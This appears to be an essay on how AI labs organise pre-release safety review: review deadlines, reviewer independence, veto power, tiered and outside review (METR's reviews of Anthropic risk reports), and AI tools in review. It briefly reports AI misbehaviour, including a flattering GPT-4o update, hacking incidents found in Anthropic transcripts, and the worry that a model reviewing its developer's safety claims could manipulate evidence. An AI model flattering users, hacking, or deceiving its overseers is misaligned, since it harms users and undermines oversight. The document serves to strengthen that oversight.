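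Deciding when the clock starts is the difficult part. If it starts with an early checkpoint, the reviewers may spend their time on a model that nobody will use. If it restarts after every change, even a small change adds days to the review. If a 20-day clock had restarted when SecureBio received updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 6, the launch would have slipped from November 17 to early December.

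Restarting the full review period would also discourage repairs. If a fix like the one to GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals would delay a launch by a month, the launch team might argue that the other safeguards were good enough without it. A better rule would give reviewers the full period for a newly trained model, and a few days to check a repair and anything it might have broken.

The rule should specify staff time as well as calendar days, because a lab could keep the 20 days and assign one tester instead of five.

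### Pay and reporting lines

An EPA assessor found a possible reproductive hazard and then had to defend the finding to managers, and more time to search wouldn't have helped with that.

Better evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a randomised trial among industrial plants in Gujarat, India, that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some readings. These auditors reported more truthfully and falsely passed far fewer plants, and the plants then cut their pollution.

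The trial changed several things at once, and later added a bonus for accuracy, so we can't tell from it how much independence would achieve without the rechecks. The auditors in Gujarat were also measuring a definite quantity, while reviewers at an AI lab make judgments that leave more room for honest disagreement, which probably makes bias harder to detect.

A lab could copy the main idea by having reviewers report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch, and by keeping launch dates and revenue out of their appraisals. Shares are harder to deal with because AI companies often pay staff partly in them, so a reviewer with a separate manager may still lose money if a launch goes badly. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers and their superiors from having a financial interest in the company, but it has no such rule for the employees who draft the risk report.

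Under the European code, signatories should give staff who assess risks enough independence, and suitable incentives, to judge them without bias. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers. This helps someone willing to become a whistleblower but does little for a tester who merely expects a poor appraisal.

Reviewers who work separately from the developers may hear late about a change in training or misunderstand an odd result. A lab can reduce these problems by letting reviewers attend development meetings and read internal records, while someone outside the development team decides their pay.

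### Authority to stop a release

Suppose that delaying a launch by two weeks would cost a company $50 million, and that the extra testing might find a flaw that would otherwise do $1 billion of harm. If the company had to pay for all of that harm, waiting would be worth it whenever the chance of finding the flaw was above 5%. If it had to pay for only a tenth, and users and the public suffered the rest, waiting would be worth it to the company only if the chance was above 50%.

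This is the case for giving the decision to someone the company doesn't judge by revenue. It also matters who can overrule that person, because if a launch executive can, the lab is back to the 50% threshold.

A veto, however, doesn't help reviewers find problems. The FDA has full legal power to refuse a drug, and the pattern near its deadlines appeared anyway. A veto can also make reviewers too cautious. If they are blamed for every disaster but get no credit when a useful product arrives on time, they will tend to hold back too many products.

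Reviewers may also hesitate to cancel a launch because it is such a drastic step. OpenAI's testers felt a vague unease about the flattering GPT-4o update, which was a reasonable basis for requesting another week but a poor one for a veto. A lab could therefore let its lead reviewer extend a review once, for a limited time, without proving that anything is wrong. A longer delay would need approval from the chief executive or the board, and anyone who overruled the reviewer would have to explain why in writing.

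The reviewer also needs a way to reach the people who can overrule an executive. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and updates its board on these reports every quarter. Quarterly updates are too slow for a launch that is days away, although the company promises to tell the board promptly about a confirmed breach that affects safety.

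### Deeper review for riskier launches

Clinical trial sponsors saved a lot of work by focusing on the riskiest sites and data, with little overall loss in the problems they corrected. A lab can likewise protect time for a few important reviews without lengthening all of them.

Suppose a lab has 160 days of review time a year for 20 launches, four of them risky, and a deep flaw takes reviewers 20 days to find on average. If every launch gets 8 days, the search model predicts that reviewers would catch 33% of deep flaws. If the risky launches get 20 days each and the others get 5, reviewers would catch 63% of deep flaws in the risky launches and 22% in the rest.

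The sorting can be fairly inaccurate and still do better than equal shares. If it puts only two of the four risky launches in the right group, average recall for the four is still 43%. It does worse than equal shares only when it puts fewer than about a quarter of them in the right group.

Most current rules have tiers of this kind. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards at its High and Critical thresholds, and Google DeepMind requires a safety case at its own thresholds. Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

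A tiered review system fails when the sorting relies on the wrong signs, or when people who want a quick launch do the sorting. The flattering version of GPT-4o was an update to an existing product, which many labs would have treated as routine. In the British cancer trials, the warning signs that staff used didn't distinguish well between good and bad sites. A lab could check its sorting by fully reviewing a few randomly chosen routine launches.

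### Spare capacity

Managers may see an idle reviewer as a waste of money, but a review team that is always busy builds up a long queue. In the simplest model of a queue, one team reviews one model at a time. Models arrive at random, and some take much longer to review than others. The average time from arrival to completion is

total time = review time / (1 − utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of the time that the team is busy. The table uses an average review of 10 working days.

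| Utilisation | Total time as a multiple of review time | Average days from arrival to completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 20 |
| 80% | 5 | 50 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 95% | 20 | 200 |

Going from 80% to 95% gets less than a fifth more work out of the team and makes everyone wait four times as long.

The formula also shows why a busy team comes under so much pressure to hurry. If a team at 95% utilisation cuts its average review from 10 days to 8, its utilisation falls to 76% and the average total time falls from 200 days to 33. Launch teams would be delighted, but probably nobody would notice that recall had fallen from 39% to 33% for a flaw that takes 20 days to find on average.

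Hiring a second team would cut the average total time even further, to about 13 days, without shortening any review, if both teams took models from the same queue. The lab would pay twice as much for reviewers, and each would be idle about half the time. They could use that time to build new tests, which METR needed for Claude Mythos 5 more than it needed extra days.

Real delays may be shorter. If every review took exactly 10 days, the total at 95% utilization would be 105 days rather than 200. A lab can also space out its launches, although training delays make that difficult. No lab would let a finished model wait for 200 days. With the launch date already set, reviewers have to shorten the review to make up for the wait.

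The EPA's backlog of new chemicals formed when its workload grew without added staff. Anthropic's policy puts its Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of allocating enough resources to carry it out, and the European code calls for adequate staff and computing power. Neither document sets a target for utilisation. Spare capacity is also easy to lose, because executives who see a free team may schedule another launch.

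### Outside review

A reviewer from another organisation doesn't rely on the launch team for promotion, but may know less, depend on the lab for access, and arrive after the decision.

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report illustrates both the benefits and the limits. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

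If models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, that reassurance won't hold for later launches as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it allowed substantial criticism without redacting anything, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

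METR's review couldn't have stopped a launch, though. The risk report assessed models as they stood in mid-July, and METR published its review on October 20. By then, Anthropic had released two newer models, which METR had examined separately. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before its board considers a report, and may require this later.

A late review can still lead to changes. After reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of AI that automates AI research, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version. OpenAI went further with its open-weight model gpt-oss, which anyone can download. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside experts spent several weeks reviewing how the company had tested what a malicious user could train the model to do. OpenAI changed its final tests in response,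 published which suggestions it had adopted, and explained why it rejected the others.

Outside review may also help before the reviewer starts reading. Anthropic found its fourth hacking incident while collecting transcripts to share with METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Access has since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. In the first results, published in November as *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

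Readers can't fully check that judgment. METR's companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing, so the public has to trust METR but no longer has to rely only on Anthropic.

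*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the officials who supervise banks from inside. The comparison is weak on authority, because bank supervisors have legal powers and the bank can't remove them.

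METR has a better record of independence than Gyges suggests. It has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the strength of its evidence and about a threshold. But METR has no power to delay a launch.

OpenAI's contracts create a similar dependence. The company never makes payment depend on an assessor's results, but assessors need its written approval to publish, so that it can protect confidential information and check the facts. An assessor who can't publish bad news until after the launch can warn only the company beforehand.

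The main government initiative so far is a voluntary accord. AI companies agreed at the White House in September 2026 to work with independent auditors, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord also covers internal controls and board oversight, Mascellino reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The European code is more specific, asking signatories to use independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

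### AI tools that do part of the review

AI tools can run thousands of tests overnight or read more records than any team could get through. This can give reviewers more time for difficult questions, but it can also give managers a reason to expect more reviews.

Citing internal documents, NPR (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, a product team generally needed human reviewers to approve a new feature. Under the new system, the team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

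Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human experts for new and complex issues. Tiering reviews this way would be sensible, but the product team's answers determine which risks the software detects. A former Meta executive also told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would create higher risks.

The reply also implies that the remaining reviewers would have more time for hard cases. In October 2025, however, Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff it needed fewer people in some roles as it replaced manual reviews with automated ones, according to Business Insider. Meta therefore used at least part of the saving to reduce staff, but this doesn't show whether the people who stayed got more or less time for each case.

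The US patent office has similar tools for searching prior art. Examiners can request a list of documents ranked by similarity to an application. In a trial that began in October 2025, software searches before the examiner starts, and the office sends the applicant a list of up to ten relevant documents. Such a tool could help most with checking for obviousness, but it could also lead examiners to stop searching after those ten documents.

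The office raised the output requirement in the same month that the trial began. That doesn't prove it was trying to turn time saved by software into more output, but examiners who had told GAO they needed more time to search got a higher target. A year later, Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said that giving examiners AI agents could shorten the review process to one year (Graham, 2026, *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads*). Applicants would benefit from a shorter wait, but his statement was not about what examiners find.

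AI labs are also tempted to use faster testing to release more updates. OpenAI designed its automated tests partly to keep up with more frequent model updates, according to The Decoder. If the number of updates grows as fast as testing capacity, reviewers get no extra time for the slower work that only people can do.

Suppose a reviewer has 20 hours for an item and spends 8 on routine checks and 12 searching for a deep problem. A new tool cuts the routine checks to 4 hours. The table uses the earlier rate for deep problems, an average of one per 20 hours of searching.

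| What the employer does with the saving | Hours allowed | Hours left to search | Recall, deep problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tool | 20 | 12 | 45% |
| Leaves it with the reviewer | 20 | 16 | 55% |
| Raises the target to match the saving | 16 | 12 | 45% |
| Overestimates the saving by 2 hours | 14 | 10 | 39% |

An employer who uses all the saved time for more reviews gets 25% more items reviewed, with no loss of recall if the tool does the routine checks as well as the reviewer did. That may be the right choice for a long queue of harmful posts. A lab with one important launch usually benefits more from deeper review than from more output. The last row is the most worrying, because a company selling a tool, or a manager who pushed for it, will tend to overestimate how much time it saves.

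The tool may also miss things. Anthropic used an AI agent for its first search for hacking incidents because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, but that search missed one. For the wider search, Anthropic scanned all the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude read the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude would not have seen an incident that showed none of these signs.

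A further problem arises when a model helps judge its own developer's safety claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well notice gaps that tired colleagues overlook, but its approval is very weak evidence about whether it can deceive its developers. Anthropic itself recommends that developers across the industry consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence once those systems do much of the work behind a risk assessment.

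A lab that adopts such a tool could keep its reviewers' hours unchanged for the first few launches and plant flaws in some test models, including kinds the tool is good at finding and kinds that are new to it. If a larger share of the planted flaws is caught, the lab will know how much the extra hours help before it decides whether to use them for another launch.
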